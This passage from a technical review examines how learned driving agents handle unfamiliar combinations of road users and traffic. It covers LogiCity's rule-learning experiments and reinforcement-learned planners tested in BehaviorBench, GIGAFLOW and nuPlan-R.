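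The rules only loosely resemble traffic law. For example, a bus goes fast whenever no rule requires it to stop or slow down. *LogiCity* introduces its notation with the rule "stop if an ambulance is close", but the full set does not include that rule. The most similar rule in the set requires a road user in an intersection to stop if an ambulance is also in the intersection.

At every step, a solver (a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical conditions) uses the facts around each road user to work out which action the rules require. All traffic other than the ego vehicle takes that action, so it never breaks a rule and always acts the same way in the same situation. The learner chooses the ego vehicle's actions without access to the rules.

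The learner receives facts about at most five road users, including the ego vehicle. If fewer are in view, zeros fill the empty places, and if there are more, the simulator leaves out the extra ones. A predicate about single road users therefore takes up 5 numbers, and a predicate about pairs takes up 5 × 5 = 25.

| Mode | Single predicates | Pair predicates | Size of input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 7 | 2 | 7 × 5 + 2 × 25 = 85 |
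| Medium | 8 | 4 | 8 × 5 + 4 × 25 = 140 |
| Hard | 11 | 6 | 11 × 5 + 6 × 25 = 205 |

In these three modes, the rules only determine when to stop. An expert mode uses the same predicates as hard mode and adds rules for slowing down and going fast. The predicate for police cars first appears in hard mode, so in the easier modes the learner cannot distinguish an ambulance with a police car from an ambulance with an ordinary car.

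### One decision in an unfamiliar scene

*LogiCity* uses a single moment from a hard-mode test to illustrate how two reinforcement learners differ. One is a standard deep Q-network (DQN), which uses a neural network to estimate the values Q(s, a) introduced earlier. The other, NLM-DQN, is a neuro-symbolic version of it.

At step 84 of episode 92, an ambulance was at the intersection and two pedestrians were in it, a combination that never occurred in training. DQN chose "normal" and drove on, while NLM-DQN correctly chose "stop".

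If the ego vehicle was an ordinary car at the intersection, the first of the two rules above required it to stop because a pedestrian was in the intersection. One pedestrian would have been enough, and the ambulance could not change the answer. In that case, no duties conflicted, and DQN failed to apply a simple rule in a scene with some extra road users.

It is unclear why DQN drove on. The ambulance may have changed DQN's output, but DQN succeeded in only 9% of hard-mode episodes, so it might have driven on without the ambulance too. Rerunning the step without the ambulance would distinguish these explanations, but *LogiCity* does not report such a test. The researchers also picked this moment as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the two learners differ.

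### How a Neural Logic Machine represents a rule

DQN feeds all 205 numbers into an ordinary network with separate weights for each one, so it has the fixed-slot problem described earlier. The "NLM" in NLM-DQN stands for Neural Logic Machine, a network design from 2019. It keeps the facts in tables, with one entry for each road user or pair, and processes them in several layers using three main operations:

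1. It copies facts about single road users into the table of pairs. "Y is at the intersection" then stands next to "Y has priority over X".
2. A small network combines the facts about each pair into new values between 0 and 1. The same network handles every pair. The new values act as invented predicates, which have no names but can stand for something like "Y is at the intersection and has priority over X".
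3. For each X, it takes the maximum of a value over all Y, which corresponds to "some Y", and the minimum, which corresponds to "every Y".

To illustrate the second rule, suppose the ego vehicle is at an intersection with an ambulance that has lower priority. A pedestrian has higher priority but is still some distance away.

| Road user Y | At the intersection | Has priority over the ego vehicle | Both |
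|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pedestrian | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Maximum | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The rule applies only if the same road user meets both conditions, so the result is the maximum of the last column. Here that is 0, so the ego vehicle does not have to stop under this rule. If a bus with higher priority arrives at the intersection, the same small network computes one more row, with a 1 in the last column, and the result changes to "stop".

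A network that takes the maximum of each column first and then combines the results computes "someone is at the intersection, and someone has priority", so it would stop by mistake in this scene. With only one other road user present, both orders of operations always give the same result, so training on such scenes could not show which one the network had learned. A Neural Logic Machine has a structure that makes the correct rule easy to express, but it can also represent the wrong one, so the training scenes still have to rule that out.

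The version in *LogiCity* has four layers, invents eight predicates at a time, and can relate up to three road users at once. One of the slowing rules needs all three, because it makes a police car slow down when two young road users are next to each other.

NLM-DQN takes the eight final values for the ego vehicle and passes them to an ordinary network, which estimates the value of each of the four actions. Training then works as in DQN. After each step, the learner moves its estimate for the action it took towards

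r + 0.99 × maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward for the step and s′ is the situation that followed. Both learners trained for 200,000 steps with the same reward, so the main difference between them is how they process the facts.

### Success rates in the test cities

Each mode has 100 test episodes. An episode counts as a success if the vehicle breaks no rule and reaches its goal within twice the number of steps needed by an "oracle", a driver that follows the true rules. A second measure counts the episodes in which a rule applied at least once and the vehicle never broke one, whether or not it arrived in time.

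| Measure | Driver | Easy | Medium | Hard | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Oracle | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Success | NLM-DQN | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Success | DQN | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Success | Random actions | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| No rule broken | NLM-DQN | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| No rule broken | DQN | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

NLM-DQN did better than DQN in every mode. With 100 episodes, the difference in medium mode could easily be chance, but the difference in hard mode is too large for that. A second training run of the same learner might also have given different results, and *LogiCity* does not report the variation between runs for these scores. In expert mode, NLM-DQN only narrowly beat the other reinforcement learners, three of which succeeded in 12% of episodes and a fourth in 13%.

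In easy mode, the vehicles yielded better than their success rates suggest, because both learners mostly erred by being too cautious. DQN broke no rule in 89% of episodes but succeeded in only 35%, so in at least 54% of episodes it obeyed the rules but was too slow. NLM-DQN did the same in at least 43% of episodes.

The second measure is better for judging yielding, although a vehicle can score well on it by barely moving. PPO, another reinforcement learner, kept the rules in 38% of hard-mode episodes but succeeded in 2%. The hard-mode result for NLM-DQN is more convincing because NLM-DQN did better than DQN on both measures.

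Even so, it broke a rule in most hard-mode episodes. This does not mean that most of its decisions were wrong, because one mistake is enough to spoil an episode. If each episode had ten occasions to yield and the errors were independent, keeping every rule in 40% of episodes would require about 91% correct decisions. DQN's 12% would correspond to about 81%. (The actual number of occasions per episode is not known.)

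All these scores come from the test cities. To measure the generalisation gap, *LogiCity* also compared results for the training and test sets of road users in medium and hard modes, averaging the two measures. Scores were substantially lower with the test sets, but the neuro-symbolic methods lost less than the others. The chart shows drops of 24%, 34% and 54%. In the hard-mode test, this average was 0.345 for NLM-DQN and 0.105 for DQN.

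### Searching for the rule itself

Another group of methods learned by imitating 100 recorded drives by the oracle. Some searched for explicit rules that explained the oracle's choices. Popper proposes a set of rules, checks it against the recordings, and uses each failure to exclude other candidates. MaxSynth tolerates errors in the data and, when time runs out, returns the best rules it has found. HRI combines rule search with neural networks. The table shows the success rates of these methods and of three networks that imitated the oracle without producing explicit rules.

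| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popper | 1.00 | timed out | timed out | timed out |
| MaxSynth | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| HRI | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.08 | conflicting rules |
| Neural Logic Machine | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Graph network | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Ordinary network | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The study's clearest success was in easy mode, where Popper and MaxSynth drove as well as the oracle in cities with road users they had not trained on. This fits the theory that a first-order rule, once found, applies to any combination, and suggests that the hard part is finding the rule.

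That difficulty grows quickly. In easy mode, a rule about X and Y can draw on 18 basic statements: seven predicates about X, the same seven about Y, and two pair predicates in either order. There are 8,568 ways to choose five of these statements, and because each statement can also be negated, there are about 274,000 candidate rules with five conditions. Hard mode has 34 basic statements, and the longest stopping rule in the full set has eight conditions, which gives about 4.6 billion candidates of that length. Search programs skip most of these, but the growth probably explains much of the failure in the harder modes.

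The researchers gave Popper and MaxSynth only 300 seconds, to match the average training time of the other methods. A longer limit might well have changed the result, so the failures don't show that rule search is impossible in medium mode.

The graph network shares its functions across road users, but in easy mode it did much worse than the ordinary network, so sharing functions was evidently not enough to do well. The Neural Logic Machine did better than both in every mode. In easy mode it never broke a rule but still failed a quarter of the episodes, so it seems to have learned to stop more often than the rules required.

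After training in easy mode, the Neural Logic Machine needed only 30% of the medium-mode data to learn the additional rules and reach its best result in that mode.

### What else changed in the test cities

The test sets of road users were both different from the training sets and more complex. For example, one training city had two old pedestrians and the test cities had four, so the counts changed along with the combinations. Old pedestrians are also exempt from both intersection rules, so doubling their number adds road users who don't yield at intersections. *LogiCity* reports no comparison learner trained in the test cities, so nobody can tell how much of the drop came from unfamiliar combinations. The denser traffic in *DriveVLM-RL* creates the same problem.

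The limit of five road users makes the problem easier because the learner never has to process a longer list than in training, although its list may be full more often.

The success rates in *LogiCity* also cover steps in which no unseen combination appears. The researchers held out whole sets of road users, but for many of the 50 to 100 steps in a typical episode, the ego vehicle may have nobody in view, or only a car of a familiar kind. The rates do not separate these steps from the others, so there is no figure for how often a learner yielded correctly when an unseen combination appeared, such as an ambulance with a police car, which is one pairing the design allows.

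The way the researchers chose the final version of each reinforcement learner may have raised the scores. They saved versions during training and kept the one that did best in separate validation cities, where the road users also differed from those in training. This favours versions that cope well with new road users. All the reinforcement learners had this advantage, so the comparison between them is still fair.

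A more basic limitation is that the rules never conflict, because anyone who sets up a city has to write rules that cannot contradict one another or halt traffic permanently. The priority numbers, for example, prevent the four-car standoff from the previous section. The other road users also obey every rule. The experiments therefore leave out combinations in which the rules give no clear answer or another road user breaks them, and these may matter most on real roads.

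### When the facts are not given

Like a privileged planner, the learners in the driving task received ground-truth information. They received more than most privileged planners do, because the predicates already express the concepts used in the rules. A planner given exact positions would still have to work out whether a car is "at the intersection" or "about to collide".

DQN succeeded less often when the researchers replaced the predicates with a labelled map of its surroundings, even though the map contained everything needed to drive perfectly. Its success rate fell from 0.35 to 0.12 in easy mode and from 0.09 to 0.01 in hard mode. In hard mode, it followed the rules in 56% of episodes, up from 12%, because it drove so cautiously that it hardly ever arrived in time.

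One of the two main experiments was a written quiz for people and language models. In the other, a network received a picture of the city, along with each road user's position, size, direction and priority, and had to predict what every road user would do next. Its first stage recognised the predicates, and its second used them to choose actions. In the "modular" version, the researchers trained the stages separately and supplied the true predicates as training answers. In the "end-to-end" version, they supplied only the correct actions.

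The researchers also varied the training cities. In the fixed setting, all 100 cities had the same set of road users in different starting positions. In the random setting, the set varied across the 100 cities. Both settings used the same test images, so this comparison shows the effect of varied training combinations more cleanly than the one between training and test cities.

*LogiCity* concludes that random sets improved both kinds of network. Both did improve on weighted accuracy, its preferred measure, but results on the other measures are mixed. The table gives the hard-mode results, with the fixed setting before the arrow and the random setting after it.

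| Network | Weighted accuracy | Ordinary accuracy | Share of stops found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, graph network | 0.23 → 0.28 | 0.49 → 0.48 | 0.57 → 0.63 |
| Modular, Neural Logic Machine | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.48 → 0.57 |
| End-to-end, graph network | 0.40 → 0.54 | 0.72 → 0.65 | 0.99 → 1.00 |
| End-to-end, Neural Logic Machine | 0.46 → 0.50 | 0.71 → 0.69 | 1.00 → 1.00 |

Weighted accuracy gives more weight to rare actions. In this test, "fast" counts for about 65% of the score and "stop" for about 7%, so most of the gain comes from recognising when a road user should go fast. Ordinary accuracy fell for all four networks. The share of stops found, which is the most relevant column for yielding, rose clearly for the two modular networks in hard mode but fell for both in easy mode, from 0.54 to 0.43 and from 0.75 to 0.67.

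There is some evidence that varied training sets help with yielding, but it is weaker than the headline result suggests. Some of the benefit may come from overlap between training and test, because with 100 random sets the training images probably included more of the combinations in the test. That would make it a weaker test of generalisation.

With random training sets in hard mode, the Neural Logic Machine version recognised 98% of cars and 77% of pedestrians, but only 25% of ambulances and 7% of police cars. It also recognised only 28% of the road users at an intersection and 33% of those in one, and the first yielding rule depends on recognising both. If the errors were independent, a system that applied the rule perfectly to the recognised facts would detect only about 9% of the cases in which one road user has to wait for another.

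The modular system found 57% of the stops, so it probably used weaker evidence as well. The end-to-end networks found nearly all of them. The images and positions therefore contained enough information to find the stops, even though the modular network often failed to identify the facts behind them. But a network that also predicts stops where none are needed can more easily find every required stop, and this column does not include those mistakes.

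### Is recognition the bottleneck?

The driving task is evidence that better recognition would not solve most of the problem, although the results above could suggest otherwise. Its learners received perfect facts and still failed most hard-mode episodes.

Shahid and Rothe (2026) studied the same question in *Grounding vs. Compositionality*, using picture versions of logic puzzles such as Sudoku. They compared a model that produced the solution in one pass with one that worked towards it in repeated steps and received feedback on each. Both recognised about 95% of the digits they had trained on.

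In one test, the clues used only digits absent from training. The step-by-step model solved 31 of 50 puzzles and the one-pass model solved 4. Neither could name the new digits, but the step-by-step model could often tell them apart, which is enough to check that no digit appears twice in a row. In another test, with harder puzzles that needed longer chains of reasoning, the step-by-step model solved 36% and the one-pass model 4%.

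Shahid and Rothe conclude that recognising symbols is not enough for a model to reason about new combinations. The conclusion is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of recognition, because the two models differed in both structure and training. A third model, which used the step-by-step method and received the true symbols, is more informative. It scored only 0.45 for satisfying the puzzle's constraints, against 0.76 for the model that learned from pictures. Shahid and Rothe suggest that practice with uncertain symbols made the reasoning more robust, but they did not test this separately.

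This is indirect evidence about driving, because new digits are new kinds of object and a puzzle has no other drivers who react. It agrees with the driving results in *LogiCity* on one point, that a learner with perfect facts can still fail to learn the rules.

### Later experiments in the same city

Researchers still use the simulator, but nobody seems to have repeated the driving test with held-out road users on newer learners. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a different task, in which a vehicle starts from a fixed cell and must reach a fixed goal by moving left, right, up or down, or stopping. During school time, pedestrians block the shortest route.

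Their method puts the safety rules in a hand-written logic program, so the vehicle does not have to learn them. The program estimates how safe each action is, and a "shield" multiplies the learner's probability of choosing the action by that estimate. Suppose the learner would go up with probability 0.8 and left with probability 0.2, and the program rates these actions as 10% and 100% safe. The products are 0.08 and 0.20. Rescaled to add up to 1, they give a probability of 0.29 for going up and 0.71 for going left.

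This check looks only one step ahead, so Ascari and colleagues trained a second network, a "critic", to estimate whether the whole drive to the next intersection would be safe. On the larger of two maps, a critic that learned during training reduced safety violations by 87% compared with a similar learner that had no shield. With a critic trained in advance, there were almost no violations.

Writing the rules by hand avoids the search problem that Popper could not solve, and such rules could in principle cover combinations that never occurred in training. The experiment did not test this, because it had only two traffic conditions, school time and not school time, and both occurred in training. It also assumed that the rules were correct and that the sensors made no errors.

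The critic may also be less general than the rules. The vehicle observes only its own coordinates and whether it is school time, so the critic learns which places on this map are dangerous. If a pedestrian stood somewhere unexpected, the written rules would apply once the vehicle reached a neighbouring cell, but the critic's estimate for the drive would not change.

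## Reinforcement-learned drivers in unfamiliar traffic

In *LogiCity*, the other road users obey every rule, so a learner never meets a driver who pushes in or one who hesitates when they should go, as real drivers sometimes do. A vehicle that practises only with drivers who brake in time may learn "go, and they will brake" instead of "give way", and nobody could tell which it had learned until the other drivers changed.

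Several groups have trained vehicles by reinforcement learning and then changed the road layout or the behaviour of the traffic. They mostly kept the same kinds of road user, so their results are only indirect evidence about new combinations.

### Early intersection studies

Kurzer, Schörner and colleagues (2021), in *Generalizing Decision Making for Automated Driving with an Invariant Environment Representation*, looked for a description of an intersection that would not depend on its layout or on the number of vehicles. They divide the ego vehicle's path into 50 patches, each one metre long. Where another vehicle's path crosses it, they calculate two times for the patch:

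time to occupancy = distance until the other vehicle's front reaches the patch / its speed

time to vacancy = distance until its rear leaves the patch / its speed

The patch also stores when the next vehicle and the ego vehicle will each arrive. All of these times are calculated as if speeds stay constant.

If a car travels at 10 metres per second and its front reaches the patch after 30 metres and its rear leaves after 37, the two times are 3.0 and 3.7 seconds. For a bus at the same speed and starting distance whose rear leaves after 44 metres, they are 3.0 and 4.4 seconds. If two vehicles follow each other too closely for the ego vehicle to pass between them, the method merges them into one long vehicle. A bus and a tight pair of cars can therefore produce the same input, so whatever the network learns about one applies to the other.

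Kurzer and colleagues trained one learner at a crossing with one lane per direction, a second at a crossing with three, and a third at both. They tested each in 13 scenarios, with 1,000 runs per scenario. The other vehicles never braked for the learner's vehicle, so it could not succeed by forcing its way through. The table shows the share of runs that the learner's vehicle finished without a collision or near-collision.

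| Test scenario | Trained on one lane | Trained on three lanes | Trained on both | Time-gap rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing, one lane per direction | 87.4% | 85.3% | 86.2% | 100.0% |
| Crossing, three lanes per direction | 58.0% | 83.9% | 74.1% | 73.0% |
| The same, followed by a second intersection | 52.8% | 64.8% | 63.3% | 85.7% |
| Following other cars | 99.2% | 91.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
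| Following slower cars | 39.3% | 97.2% | 100.0% | 88.5% |
| Average of all 13 | 76.3% | 84.2% | 85.8% | 87.7% |

Practice at the harder crossing carried over to the easier one, but not the other way around. On average, the learners did worst with two intersections in a row. That scenario resembles the bus that needs two gaps at once, because a speed that suits the first intersection may not suit the second.

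The lowest figure in the table comes from a much simpler change. The learner trained on one lane could follow other cars almost perfectly, but it failed in most runs when those cars drove more slowly. The layout was the same, so the change in the other cars' behaviour was enough to cause the failures.

Kurzer and colleagues credit their representation for the successes. That is plausible, but they didn't train a learner with a different representation for comparison. The learners' results also look less impressive next to the hand-tuned rule in the last column, which had a higher average than any of them. The rule accelerates if the ego vehicle would arrive at least 1.6 seconds before or after every crossing vehicle, and otherwise brakes.

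They also tested intersections where obstacles hid part of the side roads, and treated each hidden stretch as one long vehicle moving at the speed limit. The average success rate of the learner trained on three lanes fell from 84.2% to 71.7%, mainly because it waited too long. A learner trained with hidden lanes succeeded in 87.5% of runs.

Lee, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Driving Policy Learning with Guided Meta Reinforcement Learning*, kept the road fixed and varied the other drivers. Their ego vehicle turns left out of a side road at a T-intersection without signals. Each driver i on the main road has the reward

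Rᵢ = rᵢ + βᵢ × r_ego

where rᵢ rewards the driver's own quick and safe trip, and r_ego is the ego vehicle's reward. A driver with β = 3 gains a lot when the ego vehicle completes its turn, so it learns to give way. A driver with β = −1 loses whatever the ego vehicle gains, so it learns to block the turn. The ego vehicle does not receive β and has to estimate each driver's attitude from how the car has moved so far.

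The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) drove the other cars in half of the training scenes, and learned drivers with β between −1 and 3 drove them in the rest. The hardest tests used β values down to −3 and drivers trained with a different algorithm. An ego vehicle trained only with IDM cars often crashed into the learned drivers, while one trained with both kinds handled unfamiliar drivers better.

The variety had to include convincingly aggressive drivers. Lee and colleagues first trained separate drivers for five values of β and used them as models for the rest. When they skipped this step, the drivers meant to be aggressive were not aggressive enough, and the ego vehicle did well in its training traffic but poorly elsewhere.

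Training on varied roads also helps. *MetaDrive* (2021), which introduced a simulator that can generate its own road networks, found that learned drivers succeeded more often in new scenes when they had trained on more scenes.

### The same scenes with eight kinds of traffic

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) introduced BehaviorBench, which runs the same scenes with different drivers in the surrounding cars. The scenes start from nine-second recordings in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The researchers chose the 1,000 most interactive ones, giving the most weight to the number of road users whose paths cross the ego vehicle's, and drew another 1,000 at random.

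The surrounding cars can be any of the following:

- IDM cars
- copies of the self-play planner that the benchmark tests
- cars driven by SMART, a network that imitates recorded traffic
- cars that replay the recording
- aggressive, normal or cautious drivers, all from one self-play network with adjustable rewards
- a mixture of those three styles

Pedestrians and cyclists replay the recording in all eight settings, so only the behaviour of the vehicles changes.

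The score for one scene is

score = A × B × C × (0.2 × comfort + 0.5 × alignment + 0.3 × centring)

A is 1 if the ego vehicle caused no collision, B is 1 if it stayed on the road, and C is 1 if it reached its goal. Each is 0 otherwise, so a single failure reduces the score to zero. The terms in brackets range from 0 to 1 and measure how smoothly the vehicle drives, how closely its heading follows the lane, and how near it stays to the lane's centre. The benchmark reports the average, multiplied by 100.

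The self-play planner learned from a simple reward for reaching goals, with penalties for collisions and leaving the road, but no incentive to drive smoothly. In its own traffic, it averaged 0.25 for comfort, 0.73 for alignment and 0.64 for centring, which give about 0.61 for the bracket. With those marks it would have scored only about 61 even with no failures, so a score of 59.5 is close to the maximum.

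The table shows how this planner did in the interactive scenes. For comparison, the last column gives at-fault collisions for PDM, a rule-based planner that tries 15 variations of IDM at each step and picks the best.

| Surrounding traffic | Score | Goals reached | At-fault collisions | At-fault collisions, PDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of itself | 59.5 | 96.9% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Aggressive | 58.4 | 96.2% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
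| Normal | 54.1 | 88.8% | 3.4% | 0.7% |
| Mixture | 51.5 | 86.8% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| SMART | 48.5 | 81.5% | 4.6% | 1.0% |
| IDM | 46.7 | 80.2% | 4.0% | 1.7% |
| Cautious | 44.3 | 76.0% | 5.9% | 1.0% |
| Replayed recording | 38.8 | 63.7% | 21.2% | 3.1% |

The self-play planner caused eight times as many collisions in IDM traffic as among its own copies, while PDM's collision rate only doubled. IDM traffic may be harder for every planner, but the difference between the two increases is large enough to suggest that the self-play planner had adapted to its training partners. PDM is an imperfect comparison because it reached at most 35% of its goals, and a vehicle that mostly waits has fewer chances to hit anything.

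The self-play planner had more trouble with cautious drivers than with aggressive ones. Cautious drivers block the road more, which also kept PDM from reaching its goals, but the self-play planner caused more than six times as many collisions among them as among aggressive drivers. It had probably learned to expect other cars to keep moving.

Despite its large drop, the planner still scored higher than IDM, PDM and SMART in every kind of traffic in the interactive scenes. In the random scenes, PDM beat it in all eight kinds of traffic.

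The at-fault column is a poor measure of yielding. Under the benchmark's rules, a side-on collision is the ego vehicle's fault only if it was changing lanes, so a vehicle that drives straight out in front of crossing traffic and gets hit in the side would normally not be at fault. The run still counts as a missed goal, because every collision ends the scene. In IDM traffic, about 15% of runs neither reached the goal nor ended in an at-fault collision or an off-road exit. These runs must have ended in other collisions or run out of time, but the published figures do not separate the two.

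The 21.2% for replayed traffic needs even more caution because replayed cars never react to the ego vehicle, and human drivers would probably have braked in some of these cases. BehaviorBench also has no traffic lights or stop signs, and some recorded drivers were presumably crossing on a green light that the planner could not detect.

Distelzweig and colleagues also checked whether longer training would close the gap. They tested versions of the planner saved at different points in training, up to 100 billion steps, counting each move by a simulated vehicle as one step. At-fault collisions stayed near zero in the planner's own traffic, but in IDM traffic they remained about ten times higher and did not fall steadily. Adding reward terms for comfort and lane-keeping widened the gap.

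*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports consistent gains from more self-play experience, although its networks drive from images and learn differently. BehaviorBench showed only that more practice with the same partners did not reliably prepare the planner for other drivers.

### Conventions that only copies share

When two copies of a planner meet at a crossing, one has to go first. A simple reward for arriving safely is the same whichever goes first, as long as both follow the same convention. Self-play can therefore lead to a convention that no human driver uses.

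In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained a network by self-play on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, then tested it in 63 scenes in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither slowed down. A line on the side road marked where that car should give way. The same network drove both cars.

There were no collisions, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way to the car on the side road. Hiding the give-way line from the network changed the outcome in only one scene. The cars had learned to avoid each other without learning who has priority, because the reward included nothing about giving way at the line.

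A human driver on the main road would expect to go first. If the car on the side road also tried to go first, the two could collide, even though neither had ever collided with a driver of its own type. IDM traffic can cause a similar problem, because an IDM car responds to the vehicle ahead and may not slow down for a car about to enter from the side.

Sisask and colleagues also tested yielding to pedestrians, who appeared in the training traffic and walked along fixed paths. When a pedestrian stood waiting at a crosswalk, the vehicle stopped in 39% of 64 scenes. When the pedestrian was already crossing, it stopped in 14% of scenes, passed behind the pedestrian in 71%, and passed in front in 15%. The researchers count both stopping and passing behind as yielding, so the vehicle yielded in 85% of the scenes with a moving pedestrian.

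### Training with different rewards

One remedy is to make the training partners less alike. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, built a simulator called GIGAFLOW and trained a planner over 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving. One network drives every road user, from pedestrian-sized ones to large vehicles, but each has a different version of the reward:

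R = α₁R₁ + α₂R₂ + … + αₙRₙ

Each Rₖ covers one aspect of driving, such as reaching goals, avoiding collisions or stopping at red lights. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws most of the weights αₖ at random for every driver. Through reward conditioning, the network receives the weights of the driver it is controlling and learns what to do for any set of weights.

Suppose a driver gains 0.1 by crossing now instead of waiting, but has a 10% risk of a collision. With a collision weight of 0.2, the driver can expect 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.08 from crossing, so it crosses. With a weight of 3, the result is 0.1 − 0.1 × 3 = −0.2, so it waits. The simulator draws the collision weight evenly from 0 to 3, so about a third of drivers would cross. This example leaves out the small extra penalty that GIGAFLOW adds for speed.

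No driver receives the weights of the others, so the network can't safely assume that other cars will brake and has to respond to how each one is moving. The simulator also makes up to 5% of drivers occasionally fail to notice other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes brake for no reason. After training, the developers can choose fixed weights that produce a careful driver.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the planner on three benchmarks without training on any of them, and it beat the previous best score on each. On nuPlan it scored 93.8, against 92.2 for the best earlier planner. In Waymax, a simulator built on Waymo's recordings, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The researchers watched all of these collisions and judged that only five were both avoidable and the planner's fault.

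GIGAFLOW's planner copes with traffic controlled by IDM, the model that drives the other cars in both nuPlan and Waymax, but the planner in BehaviorBench does not. Their training partners may explain the difference. The BehaviorBench planner trained with one fixed reward, so all its partners had the same objectives. GIGAFLOW's partners ranged from timid to reckless, and IDM drivers may have fallen somewhere within that range. Distelzweig and colleagues give the same explanation, and consider reward conditioning effective but resource-intensive to train.

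Both teams report results on the same nuPlan scenes, which allows a rough comparison. A version of the fixed-reward planner, trained on nuPlan's maps, scored 67.2 overall and 91.5 for avoiding at-fault collisions. GIGAFLOW's planner scored 93.8 and 98.4. Much of the difference in the overall score comes from comfort, which the simple reward ignored, but GIGAFLOW's planner also caused fewer collisions.

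The varied rewards may not fully explain the performance of GIGAFLOW's planner. It also had a network about ten times as large, trained for ten times as many steps, and encountered the erratic drivers described above during training. No one has published its results with the other kinds of traffic in BehaviorBench, so its robustness to cautious drivers or replayed humans on that test is unknown.

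Sisask and colleagues modelled their training on GIGAFLOW, including its varied rewards, but used a much smaller network and far less driving. The varied rewards did produce different drivers: 49% of collisions involved at least one driver from the least careful tenth, compared with about 19% expected if collisions were independent of the reward weights. In Waymax, their better network collided in 2.2% of scenes, against 0.43% for GIGAFLOW's planner. Their main-road cars also gave way to side-road cars more often than not, so varied rewards alone did not teach the human convention that side-road cars give way.

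A more direct remedy is to train the planner with some human driving data. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to copy 30 minutes of human driving, then trained a second network by self-play, with a penalty for actions to which the first assigned a low probability. This reduced at-fault collisions with replayed human traffic from 2.1% to 0.7%, although the vehicle left the road slightly more often. In one example, the ordinary self-play planner squeezed through a narrow gap, while the new one waited for the other vehicles to pass. *SPACeR* (2025) uses a similar method, but with a large model of human driving as the guide.

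Their ordinary self-play planner learned from a similarly simple reward in the same simulator as the BehaviorBench planner, yet caused collisions in only 2.1% of replayed scenes. The BehaviorBench planner caused them in 21.2% of the interactive scenes and 9.5% of the random ones. The teams used different test scenes and training set-ups, so the size of the gap is not a fixed property of self-play.

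### Rankings change with the traffic

If planners adapt to particular kinds of traffic, the choice of traffic can decide which planner looks best. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested this by replacing the IDM cars in nuPlan with a model trained on human driving. The model controls the vehicles most likely to interact with the ego vehicle, and the rest replay the recording. In the table, each arrow points from the score in IDM traffic to the score in learned traffic.

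| Planner | How it decides | Random scenes | Hard scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | rules | 91.6 → 90.6 | 75.2 → 67.3 |
| IDM | rules | 72.4 → 70.8 | 62.3 → 57.5 |
| Diffusion-Planner | imitation | 83.2 → 88.5 | 68.8 → 75.7 |
| PlanTF | imitation | 78.9 → 85.0 | 60.3 → 73.4 |
| Recorded human driver | replay | 75.9 → 94.3 | 68.8 → 85.9 |

In the hard scenes, PDM-Closed (the rule-based planner called PDM above) beat both imitation planners when IDM drove the traffic but lost to both when the learned model drove it. It stayed first in the random scenes, so the reversal affects difficult interactions more than everyday driving.

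Peng and colleagues conclude that learned traffic gives a fairer test. Its cars match recorded traffic more closely, for example in how often vehicles come within a few seconds of a collision. The last row also supports their conclusion, since a benchmark that gives real human driving only 68.8 seems to penalise normal behaviour. But part of that row's rise occurs because many cars in the learned setting replay the recording, and the human driver's path already fits around them.

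The imitation planners may also have benefited from familiarity, because both they and the new traffic model learned from human driving. The self-play planner had the same advantage among its copies. Familiarity does not explain every result, because the rule-based planners in BehaviorBench did not do best in IDM traffic. *nuPlan-R* tested no planner trained by reinforcement learning, so it cannot show how GIGAFLOW's planner would have ranked.

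### Combining rules with a learned planner

Distelzweig and colleagues tried to reduce the damage from unfamiliar traffic by combining PDM with their self-play planner. At each step, the hybrid works as follows:

1. It predicts that every other road user will keep its current speed and direction.
2. PDM proposes 15 ways to continue along the lane at different speeds and scores each over the next four seconds.
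3. If at least one proposal is acceptable, the vehicle follows the best one.
4. If all of them would cause a collision, leave the road or make no progress, the self-play planner suggests its eight most likely actions. The hybrid simulates each for one second and takes the one with the best score.

The learned planner therefore takes over only when the rules find no way forward, and even then the hybrid checks the planner's output. The table shows results for the interactive scenes, with the self-play planner before the arrow and the hybrid after it.

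| Surrounding traffic | Score | Goals reached | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the self-play planner | 59.5 → 59.4 | 96.9% → 84.9% | 0.5% → 0.9% |
| SMART | 48.5 → 54.1 | 81.5% → 75.4% | 4.6% → 2.9% |
| IDM | 46.7 → 48.5 | 80.2% → 66.7% | 4.0% → 0.5% |
| Cautious | 44.3 → 47.6 | 76.0% → 67.2% | 5.9% → 1.7% |
| Replayed recording | 38.8 → 41.7 | 63.7% → 57.3% | 21.2% → 14.6% |

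The hybrid caused far fewer collisions in most unfamiliar traffic, but it reached fewer goals. Its overall score still rose because it drove more smoothly. It also had some advantage on the test because it used the benchmark's own scoring formula to choose among the learned planner's suggestions.

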